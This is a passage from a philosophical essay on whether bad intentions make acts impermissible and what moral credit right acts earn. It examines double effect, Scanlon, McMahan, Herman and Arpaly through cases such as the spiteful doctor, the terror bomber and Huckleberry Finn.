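The second doctor is not cruel, since she wants to end the patient's pain just as much as the first does. The doctrine is meant for well-meaning people who wonder whether they may cause harm in pursuing something good, because nearly everyone already condemns harming people for its own sake. It doesn't excuse every harm that the agent merely foresees. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a potentially lethal dose, however innocent her intention. The first doctor's justification also depends on how close the patient is to death, how urgent his pain is and whether he consents.

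The American philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that ending a person's life can benefit him if it spares him bad things that nothing else in his life makes up for. She used this to argue that the second doctor may also act. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, sets out her argument in steps. Doctors may relieve pain with morphine even when they know it will kill the patient, provided that death is the lesser evil for him and nothing else will work. They may also cause a patient lesser evils on purpose when his greater good requires it, such as hurting him to keep him from falling into a coma. When death is the lesser evil, it does not differ morally from other lesser evils. So a doctor may also cause death on purpose when only death will stop the pain.

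A traditional Catholic will reject the step about death, because he holds that killing an innocent person is never a permissible means. Someone who doesn't accept that absolute prohibition will find the step hard to reject. The argument doesn't extend much beyond medicine, though. Frugé notes that it is less plausible where one person suffers the harm and others benefit, as is usually the case in war.

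### The bombers, and looking inward

Elizabeth Anscombe relied on double effect when she criticised Oxford for deciding to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. As Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) explains, the doctrine allowed her to condemn the bombing of cities without becoming a pacifist. Philosophers usually discuss the point through two imaginary pilots. In McMahan's version, both are fighting in a just war, and both bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying the same buildings and killing the same children. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and he aims at the facility only because that will make the biggest explosion.

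Thomson imagines one of the pilots asking us, before he takes off, whether he may drop the bombs. If intentions matter, we have to reply that it depends on what he would intend. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes. She thinks a pilot should decide by looking at the facts, such as how important the facility is and how many people will die, and not by examining his own intentions. She told a similar story about a hospital official whom a doctor asks whether it would be lawful to give a lethal injection. She thinks the official ought to ask about the patient's condition and wishes, and that it would be absurd to ask what the doctor intends.

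McMahan replies that for most of history people have not thought it odd to say that an intention can make an act wrong, and they did not suppose that anyone should decide what to do by inspecting his own mind. A person who sincerely wants to know whether she may do something usually has no settled intention yet, because what she intends will depend on the answer. But the terror bomber has already decided why he would drop the bombs, and he might want to know whether it is permissible to drop them *for that reason*. Thomson agrees that frightening the enemy cannot justify killing the children, so McMahan concludes that the bomber ought not to act for that reason and that doing so would be impermissible.

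The reply does make sense of the question, but Thomson can reject the answer. She can say that destroying the facility justifies the raid and frightening the enemy doesn't, so the raid is permissible whichever reason the pilot acts on. McMahan's conclusion requires the further claim that a person acts permissibly only if he acts for an acceptable reason, which is what the two sides dispute.

*We don't torture* (Holton 2017) gives a different reason for looking inward. Temptation distorts people's judgement of the facts, so a tempted person who considers the case on its merits will often talk himself into the wrong answer. Holton cites research showing that dieters who plan to immediately freeze leftovers lose more weight than those who only have the goal of losing weight, but lose the advantage if they add "because I want to remain slim" to the plan. Thinking about the reason gives them a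 chance to reconsider. Holton thinks that moral resolutions such as "I don't torture" work in the same way, and that a person has to know what he is up to in order to tell whether he is keeping one. The spiteful doctor would therefore be wise to examine her motives, since malice might affect which drug she thinks is best. However, Holton admits that this alone does not support double effect, because if someone chooses well without examining himself, nothing is missing from what he did.

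### Scanlon on deciding and appraising

Scanlon agrees with Thomson that it would be odd to consult one's intentions, and he tries to explain why people are tempted to think otherwise. In his and Dancy's pair of papers, he says that we can use a moral principle beforehand to decide what to do, or afterwards to appraise how someone decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. Looking back, you might say that I went wrong in treating my own profit as a good enough reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't break it, you would have said "because you promised", not "because you would be aiming at a profit". The act is wrong because I promised, and my greed explains how I failed to give the promise its proper weight.

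Scanlon thinks that defenders of double effect mistake a fault in the agent's reasoning for what makes the act wrong. In his main example, five hospital patients need organs and a sixth needs a drug. The staff withhold the drug so that the sixth patient will die and they can use his organs. According to Scanlon, this is wrong because the staff have a duty to treat him, and other people's need for his organs is not an exception to that duty. The staff do intend his death, but Scanlon thinks this is not why they do wrong, though it can seem to be.

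Scanlon treats the bombers similarly. In war, an army may use deadly force for a military objective if it takes care to spare civilians and the expected deaths are in proportion to the objective. Civilians are not a military objective, so a raid on a city with nothing of military value in it, which could only kill civilians, has no justification, whatever the pilots are thinking. This principle does not distinguish between McMahan's two pilots, who bomb the same facility, and Scanlon accepts that. He says a raid that hits a munitions plant and also terrifies the country is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

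This is less shocking than it sounds, because people who are sure that terror bombing is wrong are probably thinking of attacks on cities, where the facts differ as well as the intentions. A better objection comes from the discussion recorded by Pomona College. Scanlon's rule in a later essay allows force that is very likely to bring a military advantage. If making the enemy surrender counts as one, as it seems to, the rule might allow terror bombing. To rule it out, Scanlon has to say that an army may not gain its advantage *through* the deaths of civilians. That brings him close to the third condition of double effect, although he could still state the restriction without mentioning intentions.

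*Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) draws a general test from Scanlon's approach. We take an act that seems wrong because of a bad intention, suppose that the agent is merely negligent instead, and see whether the act is still wrong. For example, you may not buy rat poison for your neighbour in order to help him kill his wife. But you also may not buy it without that aim if you have good grounds for believing that he is trying to kill her. The test gives a plausible account of the torturer's doctor, since a colleague who did not want the torture to continue, but knew that it would, would have much the same reason not to revive the prisoner. It works less well for McMahan's terror bomber. Without his intention, he becomes the tactical bomber, whom both sides believe to be acting permissibly. So the test shows that some acts would be wrong even without the bad intention, but it leaves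 open whether others would be permissible without it.

### When intentions do matter for Scanlon

Scanlon thinks intentions are sometimes relevant to what a person may do, partly because they help to predict what will happen. This is a natural way to understand Mill's tyrant. Anyone deciding whether to throw the tyrant a rope needs to know what he plans to do with the man he pulls out.

Second, people sometimes deal with one another only because they assume certain intentions. Scanlon imagines telling a close friend about his plans to run for office when the friend secretly intends to run for the same post. The friend ought to stop him. He also imagines pouring out his troubles to someone who secretly plans to turn them into a comic novel. The listener may do wrong even if he never writes any of it. Lillehammer's summary of *Moral Dimensions*, the 2008 book in which Scanlon developed these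 ideas, includes a similar case in which a rich relative is generous to an heir because she believes that he cares about her health. It is wrong of the heir to exploit this belief or to encourage it by pretending. In each case Scanlon traces the wrong to misleading people or taking advantage of their mistake, which he considers more basic than the intention.

Otherwise, an intention affects only what he calls the *meaning* of the act, which is the significance, for the agent and for other people, of the agent's willingness to do it for that reason. If a man phones his sick grandfather only to stop his mother nagging him, the call means less than it would if he cared. The grandfather could reasonably be hurt to find out, but he would have no reason to wish that his grandson had not been permitted to call. The grandson ought to call in a better spirit.

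Lillehammer doubts that an act's meaning can always be separated so neatly from its permissibility. He imagines an official who makes you show your papers only because he enjoys his power over you. Asking for papers may not be wrong in general, but it would not be absurd to think this request wrong, partly because of the reason behind it. Scanlon explains the wrong of racial discrimination by the insult it expresses and by how widely shared attitudes shut people out of important goods. Widely shared attitudes and lost goods don't explain what is wrong with a single official amusing himself. An insult might explain it, but the official's reason is part of what makes his request an insult.

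### Choosing one's reasons

Thomson and Scanlon also have an argument from choice, which resembles Ross's argument that nobody can have a duty to act from a motive he lacks. Scanlon describes a woman who hates a man and would be happy to see him die. She saves his life only because, if he died now, her political rival would inherit his money and use it to campaign. A defender of intention might say that she should have saved him for the right reason. Scanlon replies that permissibility applies only to alternatives a person can choose between, and that she cannot choose what to see as a reason, any more than she can choose what to believe. She can only save him for her bad reason or let him die, and she is certainly permitted to save him.

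McMahan points out that this case isn't a problem for defenders of intention, because there is nothing wrongful about wanting to limit a rival's campaign funds or about saving a life in order to do it. They require people only to avoid acting for wrongful reasons, not to act for the best one. Fear of prison, for example, is an unimpressive but acceptable reason not to steal.

He then argues that Scanlon's principle has an absurd consequence. Suppose that a man could easily save a stranger's life but would get nothing out of it, not even gratitude. The only reason to save her is that she will otherwise die, and he doesn't see that as a reason. If he cannot choose to see it as one, he cannot choose to save her. Scanlon's principle would then imply that it isn't wrong for him to let her die. This seems to be a serious difficulty, since we don't excuse people from rescuing others just because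 they don't care enough to see the point of it.

Others find a different gap in the argument. Pruss (2020), in *Reasons as construals*, restates it as two premises. I cannot choose which reasons I take myself to have, and if I act rationally, I act for all the reasons I take myself to have for the act. He thinks "reasons I take myself to have" changes meaning between the two. It certainly can, since a pilot might believe that killing the children would shorten the war, and that this counts in favor of doing it, yet refuse to make that his reason for bombing. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Scanlon that intentions have no basic bearing on permissibility, but he too rejects the argument from choice, along with the argument that it would be odd to consult one's intentions. He thinks the best evidence for his side is that nobody has explained why a bad intention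 should make an act impermissible.

### What the victims can object to

A bad intention might make an act impermissible because victims have a right not to be harmed for bad reasons. Kamm denies that they have this right. She argues that if the tactical bomber may bomb the facility and kill the children in the hospital, the children cannot insist that the terror bomber hold back merely to keep his intention from causing the bombing. His intention makes no difference to what happens to them.

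McMahan answers with a case in which most people do think that a victim has a right of this kind. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could stop the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, an injury serious enough that you are permitted not to fire. You also know that the man's organs could save several other people and that the murderer may damage them. So you shoot the man in the head yourself, which breaks your bones but keeps his organs usable. He would have died at the same time anyway, so he loses nothing by your killing him, yet it seems that you may not do it and that he has a right against it. Kamm and Thomson both believe that killing is often worse than letting die. If a victim can have a right against being killed even when respecting it would make no difference to his fate, McMahan sees no reason why he can't also have a stronger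 right against being killed on purpose than against being killed as a side effect. Warren Quinn had proposed that people's rights are sensitive to intentions in this way.

This is a fair reply to Kamm, since it shows that her objection would also count against a distinction she accepts. But even if Quinn is right, his proposal does little to show that the spiteful doctor acts impermissibly. On his view, a bad intention makes it worse to infringe someone's right not to be harmed, and the doctor infringes no such right, since her patient receives the correct treatment and recovers.

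### Herman's emergency doctor

Barbara Herman's examples are more relevant, because in them nobody seems to suffer any harm. Pomona College's page on her reply to Scanlon describes an emergency room doctor who follows the rule "treat the white patients first". On this shift the patients with the worst injuries all happen to be white, so he treats the people he should treat first. Herman thinks he obviously does wrong. In another example, someone promises to be at a certain place and forgets, but turns up for an unrelated reason. Herman thinks this is wrong too, and that Parfit's gangster does wrong in paying for his coffee.

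Her view that people are obligated to have good motives assumes that motives are products of reasoning, not feelings that simply come over us. She answers Ross's argument from "ought implies can" by saying that we can reason as we should, so we can have a duty to do so. This answer is more convincing for the emergency doctor, who could drop his rule immediately, than for someone who has to stop hating a patient before the ambulance arrives.

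The Pomona page proposes a test: if someone acted wrongly, he should have done something else. This seems at first to favour Scanlon, because nobody thinks that the doctor should have treated different patients, that the promiser should have left, or that the gangster should have kept his money. But Herman does think that they should have done something else. The writer ends up undecided, still finding it odd to say that the gangster or the forgetful promiser did wrong, but admitting that the doctor's case is "pretty good for Herman's side".

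The doctor is a better example than the other two because his patients are entitled to have him rank them by need, not just to end up in the correct order. A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin wrongs him, even though the verdict is correct, because the man was owed a trial. Similarly, a black patient with a sprained wrist waits no longer than she should, but she can complain that her place in the queue had nothing to do with her wrist. Scanlon could accept this complaint, since the doctor's rule is a way of running the queue, and anyone deciding how to run a queue has decisive reasons against it. The forgetful promiser owed his friend his presence, and the friend got it. His forgetting was a fault, but he committed it before he turned up. The gangster paid the seller the price of the coffee, and it is hard to find anything else the seller was entitled to.

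### Kinds of act and particular acts

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect without the claim that Thomson attacked. He argues that she and others misunderstood the doctrine as making an act's permissibility depend on the intentions of the particular person who does it. He thinks that it concerns kinds of act. Bombing a munitions plant is permissible if a good person could act on some justification for it without intending harm to the innocent as an end or a means. The tactical bomber could act on such a justification, so the raid is permissible even when the terror bomber flies the plane, though he acts badly. By the same reasoning, either doctor may inject the morphine.

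Frugé argues that this "possible intentions" version leads to a contradiction. If an act is permissible because someone could do it with a good intention, then by parallel reasoning it is impermissible if someone could do it with a bad one. The morphine injection could be given with either intention, so it would be both permissible and impermissible. To avoid this, FitzPatrick has to treat possible good intentions as more important than possible bad ones. Frugé sees no reason to do so. The terror bomber actually has the bad intention, so if anything the good one is more remote.

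FitzPatrick has a better answer than Frugé allows. A possible good intention matters to him only because it shows that the act has an adequate justification, and one is enough, even if someone could do the same thing from a bad intention. A person could do almost anything with a bad intention, even give a child an apple, so the parallel principle would forbid nearly everything. We have reason to reject that principle whatever we think of double effect. But FitzPatrick's version concedes Thomson's point, because it makes an agent's actual intention irrelevant to whether he may go ahead.

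Matthew Hanser, by contrast, applies the question of permissibility directly to particular acts. *Intention and permissibility* (Saemi 2009) explains his distinction between asking whether a kind of act is permissible and asking whether someone *acted permissibly* in doing it. Driving to the shop is normally permissible, but I act impermissibly if I drive there in my neighbour's car without asking. According to Hanser, a person acts permissibly only if the reasoning on which he acts really does justify what he does. So there must be a good reason for the act, and he must act on it. On this view, Thomson's argument about looking inward doesn't apply to Hanser's claim. The pilot's question before take-off is whether a kind of act is permissible, which the facts settle, while our judgement of him afterwards is about whether he acted permissibly in doing it.

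Saemi objects that on Hanser's account people can do harmless and even beneficial things impermissibly. For example, a man who sticks pins in a doll, believing that this will kill his enemy, would be acting impermissibly, although he harms no one. How serious this objection is depends on what "impermissible" means. If it means that he should have left the doll alone because something bad would come of it, Hanser's verdict is false. If it means only that his reasoning did not justify what he did, the verdict is true, but most of us would express it by blaming the man.

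In *Explaining Deontic Status by Good Reasoning*, Hlobil takes a position between FitzPatrick's and Hanser's. On this view, an act is permissible for someone if good reasoning that would lead her to it is available to her, whether or not she uses it. This ties permissibility to good reasons, but an act can still be permissible for someone who ignores them.

### The spiteful doctor again

Thomson gives an example very close to the spiteful doctor. Alfred's wife is dying, and he wants her to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison to give to her, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her. McMahan thinks the question of whether he may is badly put. In his view, Alfred may give it to her with an acceptable intention, and may even be required to, but he may not give it to her with the intention of killing her. Alfred's unwillingness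 to give it with any other intention doesn't make this permissible, because people cannot gain permissions by refusing to do what they ought.

Alfred's mistake about the drug complicates his case. While he thinks it is poison, he knows of no decent reason to give it to her. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that confounding factors affect the well-known cases in which Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon find people acting permissibly with bad intentions. In cases without such factors, he argues, an intention can clearly make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. The spiteful doctor, by contrast with Alfred, knows what the drug is and what it is for. Her case still has two versions, since she may merely hope that the patient will die or may choose the correct treatment because it has a small risk of killing him.

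| View | She merely hopes that he will die | She treats him because it might kill him |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect, on Mangan's conditions | permissible | impermissible |
| Thomson | permissible | permissible |
| Kamm | permissible | permissible |
| Scanlon | permissible | permissible |
| FitzPatrick | permissible | permissible, though she acts badly |
| Hlobil | permissible | permissible |
| McMahan | permissible | impermissible with that intention |
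| Hanser | permissible | impermissible |
| Herman | wrong, unless the patient's need is part of her reason | wrong |

Scanlon's verdict needs a qualification. Patients let hospital staff cut them open and drug them because they assume the staff are trying to make them better. If the doctor's patient was well enough to choose and would have refused her had he known her feelings, she may wrong him by deceiving him about them. She could avoid that by calling a colleague or telling him the truth. An unconscious patient has made no such choice, so she is free to treat him herself.

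Suppose that Alfred's drug is so rare and expensive that he has no duty to give it away. Despite his severe-sounding verdict on the second version, McMahan thinks that we should then encourage Alfred to give the drug to his wife, even though he would believe he was murdering her. Thomson had said that if we really thought this impermissible, we ought to be ashamed of wanting him to do it. McMahan replies that each of us is responsible mainly for our own intentions, and that we have little reason to prevent a wrong that consists only in someone else's. For the same reason, he thinks that a commander who has to choose between an incompetent pilot with good intentions and a skilled one who wants to terrorise the enemy may send the skilled one.

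So even McMahan would have the nurse telephone the spiteful doctor, and he would want the doctor to give the treatment. He would advise her to give it with a different aim, which is good advice but doesn't change what she should do to the patient. Scanlon would give her the same advice and call it a criticism of her reasons. The remaining disagreement is about whether "impermissible" can apply to the way she does something she ought to do. Thomson seems right about whether the doctor should give the drug, because that depends on the patient's illness and the chance that the drug will cure him.

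A defender of the motive claim who uses the word more strictly can still say that the doctor who treats the man because the drug might kill him acts impermissibly. The doctor who merely hopes he will die is harder to condemn, because her act is permissible under double effect and according to both McMahan and Hanser, so she is the safer counterexample to the motive claim.

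## What credit a good deed earns

People who agree that the spiteful doctor may give the treatment are still unlikely to admire her for it. Philosophers who ask what credit, or moral worth, a right act earns usually begin with a few pages of Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785).

### The shopkeeper and the philanthropist

Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that Kant never denies that the shopkeeper does the right thing. Kant denies only that he earns any esteem for it.

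Kant's other example is a philanthropist who helps people gladly until grief leaves him unmoved by their troubles. He forces himself to help them anyway, because it is his duty. According to Kant, only this later help has "genuine moral worth". Kant also admires a man who is cold by temperament and has to make himself help.

Kant still valued kindness. As Arpaly explains in a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, he thought that sympathy deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He even thought that people ought to cultivate it, because it often leads them to do right without being prompted by duty. He withheld esteem because motives other than duty produce right acts only when circumstances are favourable, just as the shopkeeper is honest only while honesty is profitable.

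On a strict reading, Kant gives no credit to anyone who has another motive besides duty. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, imagines someone who helps a friend move house because he promised to and because he enjoys it. The strict reading implies that he would have done better to resent helping. Fearnley grants that this may be unfair to Kant, and many present-day Kantians allow other motives alongside duty.

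### Huckleberry Finn

Kant's followers and their critics agree that the shopkeeper earns no credit, but they disagree about what he lacks. Arpaly thinks he doesn't respond to the reasons that make fair pricing right. On her account, people earn credit for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, such as that someone needs help. Markovits (2010) defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, and both are versions of the *right-reasons account*.

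On the rival *rightness account*, which is closer to Kant's, an agent earns credit by doing a right act because it is right. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016) requires both a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that this act is right. Zoë Johnson King requires only that the agent do the right thing deliberately, which takes just a belief that the act is right, as Tal and Tierney (2023) explain in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*.

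The two accounts usually give credit to the same people, but they differ on Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He decides to turn Jim in because he thinks it is right, but when he gets a perfect chance, he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak and bad, and gives up on being good.

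On the rightness account, Huck earns no credit for helping Jim, because he thinks it is wrong and so does not do it because it is right. On the right-reasons account, his credit depends on what moved him. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the example into philosophy, thought Huck was merely soft-hearted. Arpaly prefers a reading on which weeks of talking with Jim have led Huck to see him as a person like himself, although Huck never puts this into words. He apologises to Jim, which his society would have thought absurd. On that reading, Jim's humanity moves Huck to help him and also makes helping him right, so Huck earns credit.

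Arpaly also describes someone who wants to do right but earns no credit. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing because he thinks it is right, yet it is hard to admire him for it. Sliwa could reply that Ron doesn't *know* that sparing Tamara is right, because his belief rests on a false principle. It is harder to deny him credit under Johnson King's weaker condition.

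Tal and Tierney think each account is half right. They argue that wrongdoers seem more blameworthy both when they disregard doing right and when they disregard the people they harm. They conclude that concern for doing right and concern for the people affected both influence how much credit a right act earns.

Arpaly replies that the two accounts cannot be combined. She starts from Kant's thought that a good will keeps its value even when it fails. If a motive earns credit when it leads to a right act, then someone who does wrong from that motive through an honest mistake is not to blame. So if wanting to do right earns credit, we must excuse a Nazi who sincerely believes that his crimes are his duty. False moral beliefs would then excuse people just as false factual beliefs do. If Eve gives Sasha poison that she honestly thinks is vitamins, she is not to blame. But if she gives him vitamins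 that she thinks are poison, she earns no credit, even if she does it only because she enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives credit for wanting to do right must deny it to Huck, who believes that his act is wrong.

The weak point is the comparison between Eve and Huck. Eve cannot be giving Sasha the pill for the sake of his health if she thinks it is poison, so her mistake prevents her from acting for the reason that makes the act right. Huck can still respond to Jim's humanity despite his mistake. Someone who wants to combine the accounts can use this difference to defend Huck, but still has to decide what to say about the sincere Nazi.

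### Doing right by accident

Both sides say that an act has no worth if the agent does right only by accident. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, explains what kind of accident this is. If you fall off a balcony and I happen to be standing underneath, I save you by accident. If I save you because you owe me money, I save you on purpose, but given my motive, it is an accident that what I do is *right*.

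Kantians use this idea to argue against sympathy as a motive. Barbara Herman describes a helpful person who sees someone struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and helps carry it, without considering that the person may be stealing it. Sliwa's example is Jean, who drives a friend to an important meeting to spare him a great embarrassment. Sliwa asks what Jean would have done if the only way to spare him had been to kill his ex-boyfriend.

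Isserow thinks this is somewhat unfair to sympathetic people, few of whom are so indiscriminate. She would gladly help a friend set up a computer, but she would not help a friend detonate a nuclear bomb. She also reports Thomas Hurka's point that the sense of duty can mislead people just as sympathy can. A conscientious person might help the art thief because she wrongly believes that her duty to help outweighs the owner's rights. Sliwa's requirement that the person know the act is right is meant to rule out such cases, because someone who knows this cannot be mistaken about it.

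But a good deed may earn credit even if the person doesn't know it is right. In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Sinhababu (2024) imagines two people who text a wise rabbi for moral advice. The rabbi answers one of them. A thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone answers the other and happens to give the same advice. Only the first person knows that the advice is right, but both believe it with equally good reason and follow it. Sinhababu thinks they earn the same credit. That seems correct, because the second person was lucky that the thief gave good advice, but there is nothing wrong with her motive.

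Philosophers also dispute whether an act can be non-accidental without being *reliable*. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that people who pursue profit always do right. The shopkeeper would be perfectly reliable there, but his honesty would still be an accident in the relevant sense. She compares him to a person who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a fine novel for a reason unrelated to its quality. If she is right, what matters is whether the agent's reason matches what makes the act right. Isserow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She thinks it is enough for an agent to act competently from morally relevant concerns, whatever she might have done elsewhere.

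### The murderer doctor's record

Suppose a doctor who has committed murders saves a patient out of pity. On the right-reasons account he earns credit, because the patient's need both makes the rescue right and moves him to do it. His killings don't change either fact, so they could reduce his credit only by revealing something about his pity for this patient.

Arpaly thinks a wrongdoer's good deeds can earn credit. She holds that the amount depends on how deeply the person cares, and that character matters only as a sign of this. Her example is Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. We think well of him for coming in with a migraine because his attendance suggests devotion to his students. If we learned that he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory, his record would no longer impress us. A teacher who became devoted to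 his students only a few months ago could deserve as much credit as Steve, although we might wait to see whether his devotion lasted.

Arpaly's closest case to the murderer doctor is Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. His diaries and some of his speeches show that he had frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he put down to fatigue and easily overcame. Arpaly supposes that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, she thinks he deserves almost no credit, because his compassion is shallow and he acts on it only because he is exhausted, while Huck doesn't need to be tired to help Jim.

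So the murderer doctor could resemble either of them. If he kills whenever it suits him and spared this patient in a sentimental mood that any small distraction would have ended, he is like Goebbels. If he sits up all night with the patient, at some sacrifice, his concern for this man may be quite deep, whatever he feels about others. His record makes the first case more likely, but the second is still possible, and if it is true, the rescue earns him real credit.

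The rightness account, by contrast, gives him the same credit as an honest doctor who acts from the same motive. Neither earns credit if moved by pity alone, but both do if they act because they know that saving the patient is right. Tal and Tierney quote Johnson King's view that someone with stronger moral concern deserves more praise for her character, but not more praise for acting rightly.

Spielthenner's view sounds more like the character claim, because he holds that the agent's whole personality makes an act morally good or bad. But his examples involve traits that show in the act itself. A driver who overtakes on a bend doesn't want to hurt anybody, but we blame him for his recklessness, which is not a motive. A person who gives a noisy party without thinking of the neighbours is thoughtless in giving it. The murderer doctor's cruelty doesn't show in how he treats this patient, so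 these examples give no reason to think the rescue is bad.

### The dog-lover

Markovits thinks that an act has no less worth just because the agent might not have done it if it had required a greater sacrifice. In her example, a fanatical dog-lover risks his life to save a group of strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. She thinks the rescue deserves no less credit for that. Her example tests the objection that the murderer doctor's compassion is unreliable, since on another night he might have killed the same man. Isserow agrees with Markovits, and says that people who count such facts against an act confuse the worth of the act with the virtue of the person.

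Fearnley thinks that what the agent would have done matters, within limits. To earn credit, an agent must do right for the right reasons and be disposed to do so in a range of normal circumstances. An agent earns more credit the more of these circumstances she would act well in. Circumstances are normal if they fit what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. Fearnley gives the example of Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity but would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start. Broken ankles at the start line are unusual, so it doesn't count against Aisha that she would have dropped out. The dog-lover doesn't lose credit either, because dogs and groups of strangers rarely need heroic rescue at the same time.

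This sounds bad for the murderer doctor, but Fearnley says she is measuring the strength of a particular motive, not the person's overall disposition to act well. She gives the example of Lola, who donates a £500 work bonus to UNICEF without hesitation. Even if Lola is usually not very generous and gives only because of an uncharacteristic urge to relieve suffering, Fearnley thinks she earns just as much credit as a virtuous donor. We should treat the murderer doctor the same way and ask whether the compassion he feels tonight would survive ordinary obstacles, such as hunger or a rude patient. The fact that he felt nothing last month is a separate matter.

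Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, gives more weight to what a person would have done in other circumstances. He discusses Oskar Schindler, the German businessman who saved hundreds of Jewish workers, and asks whether it matters that Schindler might not have done so if things had been slightly different. He concludes that what someone would have done matters, but less than what he did. Judging a person only by what he would have done would be like judging a driver only by a standardised test and ignoring the accidents he actually caused. On Sorensen's view, the doctor's readiness to kill would reduce his credit. But Sorensen is asking how admirable Schindler is as an agent, which is closer to a question about the person than to one about a single rescue.

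Markovits seems right about the dog-lover. His willingness to choose his dog over the strangers shows how much he loves the dog, not that he cares little about strangers, since he has just risked his life for them. What an agent would have done is useful evidence of what moved him, and Fearnley herself describes it as a way of measuring the strength of a motive, but it doesn't itself add to or reduce the credit he earns.

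### A politician at the food bank

Fearnley's test is mainly useful for mixed motives. In her example, a politician volunteers at a food bank because it will help her career and because she wants to relieve suffering. Either motive alone would have been enough. On the right-reasons account, the politician seems to earn credit because at least one of her motives responds to what makes volunteering right.

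Herman objects that the two motives may cooperate only by luck. Suppose that on the morning of the visit the politician learns that the press will call her a hypocrite, because her own welfare cuts have sent people to food banks. Her career now gives her a reason to stay away. If she would stay away, her good motive produced a right act only because her selfish motive happened to favor it too. Fearnley accepts this as a relevant test, since hostile press coverage is a normal part of political life. She supposes that the politician's concern is "fleeting and feeble" and would fail in many such situations, and she concludes that the politician earns no credit.

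That verdict is too harsh for the case as Fearnley first describes it. The example requires that the politician's concern be enough by itself to make her go, and a concern so feeble probably would not be. Benjamin Ferguson suggested a gentler test, in which the selfish motive is absent. Suppose that no reporter takes any interest. A politician who would still go is moved by the hungry people, and it seems wrong to say that she earns nothing because she would not also sacrifice her career for them. Whether she would go despite bad press affects how much credit she earns.

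A doctor who cares about his patient can deserve some credit for coming even if he wouldn't have come without the fee. Arpaly compares two students in a compulsory calculus course. One has always wanted to take calculus but was afraid to, and is grateful for the requirement. The other is there only because of the requirement. Neither would have enrolled otherwise, but their professor would be unjust to see them as alike. A doctor is like the first student if he is a little glad of the fee because it gets him out of bed to do something he thinks worth doing.

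### Blame for a permissible act

A person can do right without earning credit, and it seems she can also do something permissible and deserve blame. Arpaly distinguishes two faults that could make her blameworthy. One is indifference, as when a woman snaps at a colleague to relieve her own feelings and doesn't care that he is hurt. The other is ill will, as when she snaps *in order* to hurt him. Other things being equal, ill will is worse, because she is attracted to the act by the hurt it causes, which is what counts against it.

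Both examples are of wrong acts, though, and most philosophers think that a person can be blameworthy only for something wrong. Tal and Tierney's term "moral counterworth" covers only wrong acts for which the agent deserves blame. Many people want to blame Eve when she gives Sasha vitamins that she believes are poison. Arpaly says that if Eve is trying to poison him, we can blame her for the attempt, which is wrong even though giving him vitamins isn't. She names Michael Zimmerman as an exception to the majority view, since he thinks that people can be blameworthy for right acts, and even that Huck is.

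Blaming Eve for the attempt works well, as does blaming the spiteful doctor who chooses the correct drug because it has a small chance of killing her patient. It works less well for the doctor who merely hopes her patient will die, because she isn't attempting anything wrong. If she deserves blame, it must be for her hatred, which is not an act, or for giving the treatment, which she was permitted to do. People who say she is to blame "for what she did" probably have in mind her hatred and what Scanlon would call the meaning of her act. On Zimmerman's view, they can mean it literally. Either way, the patient's complaint is that she wishes him dead.

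### The paid doctor and the spiteful doctor

Like the shopkeeper, the paid doctor earns no moral credit on either account. He may observe his patient's symptoms closely, but he cares about them only because a patient who recovers will pay the bill. Defenders of the right-reasons account deny such people credit by requiring the agent to care about the other person's need for its own sake. On the rightness account, he earns no credit because, even if he knows he ought to treat the patient, that isn't why he does it.

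Isserow notes that for Marcia Baron and several other Kantians, duty can work in the background, as a limit on what the agent is willing to do. On their view, a doctor who works for the money but would never abandon a patient who couldn't pay might earn credit, even on nights when he thinks only about the fee. The paid doctor discussed earlier would have gone home if the patient couldn't pay, so he doesn't meet even this condition.

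The spiteful doctor also earns no credit for giving the right treatment out of habit or fear of dismissal, and she deserves blame if she gives it because it might kill the patient. Another doctor might hate her patient just as much and hope that he will die, but treat him properly because she knows that she ought to. On the rightness account she earns full credit, like Kant's cold philanthropist. Arpaly is less impressed by the philanthropist, because someone who has to force himself to help even at the best of times usually cares only half-heartedly. But she admits that coldness can have many causes, and that a cold man may be making a serious effort to become better. The second doctor may likewise care a good deal about her patients' lives and be struggling against a grudge. If so, she earns credit on both accounts, even though she hopes her patient will die.

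## Whether everything a bad person does is bad

The murderer doctor's rescue refutes the character claim unless something about the man alone makes the rescue bad. The Stoics thought something did, because they held that only a wise man can act well. Several Christian theologians agreed, but said this of the believer instead of the wise man. Both groups argued generally, rather than about murderers in particular, that someone whose mind or heart is in the wrong condition cannot do anything good, however useful his deeds are.

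### Returning a deposit, and returning it justly

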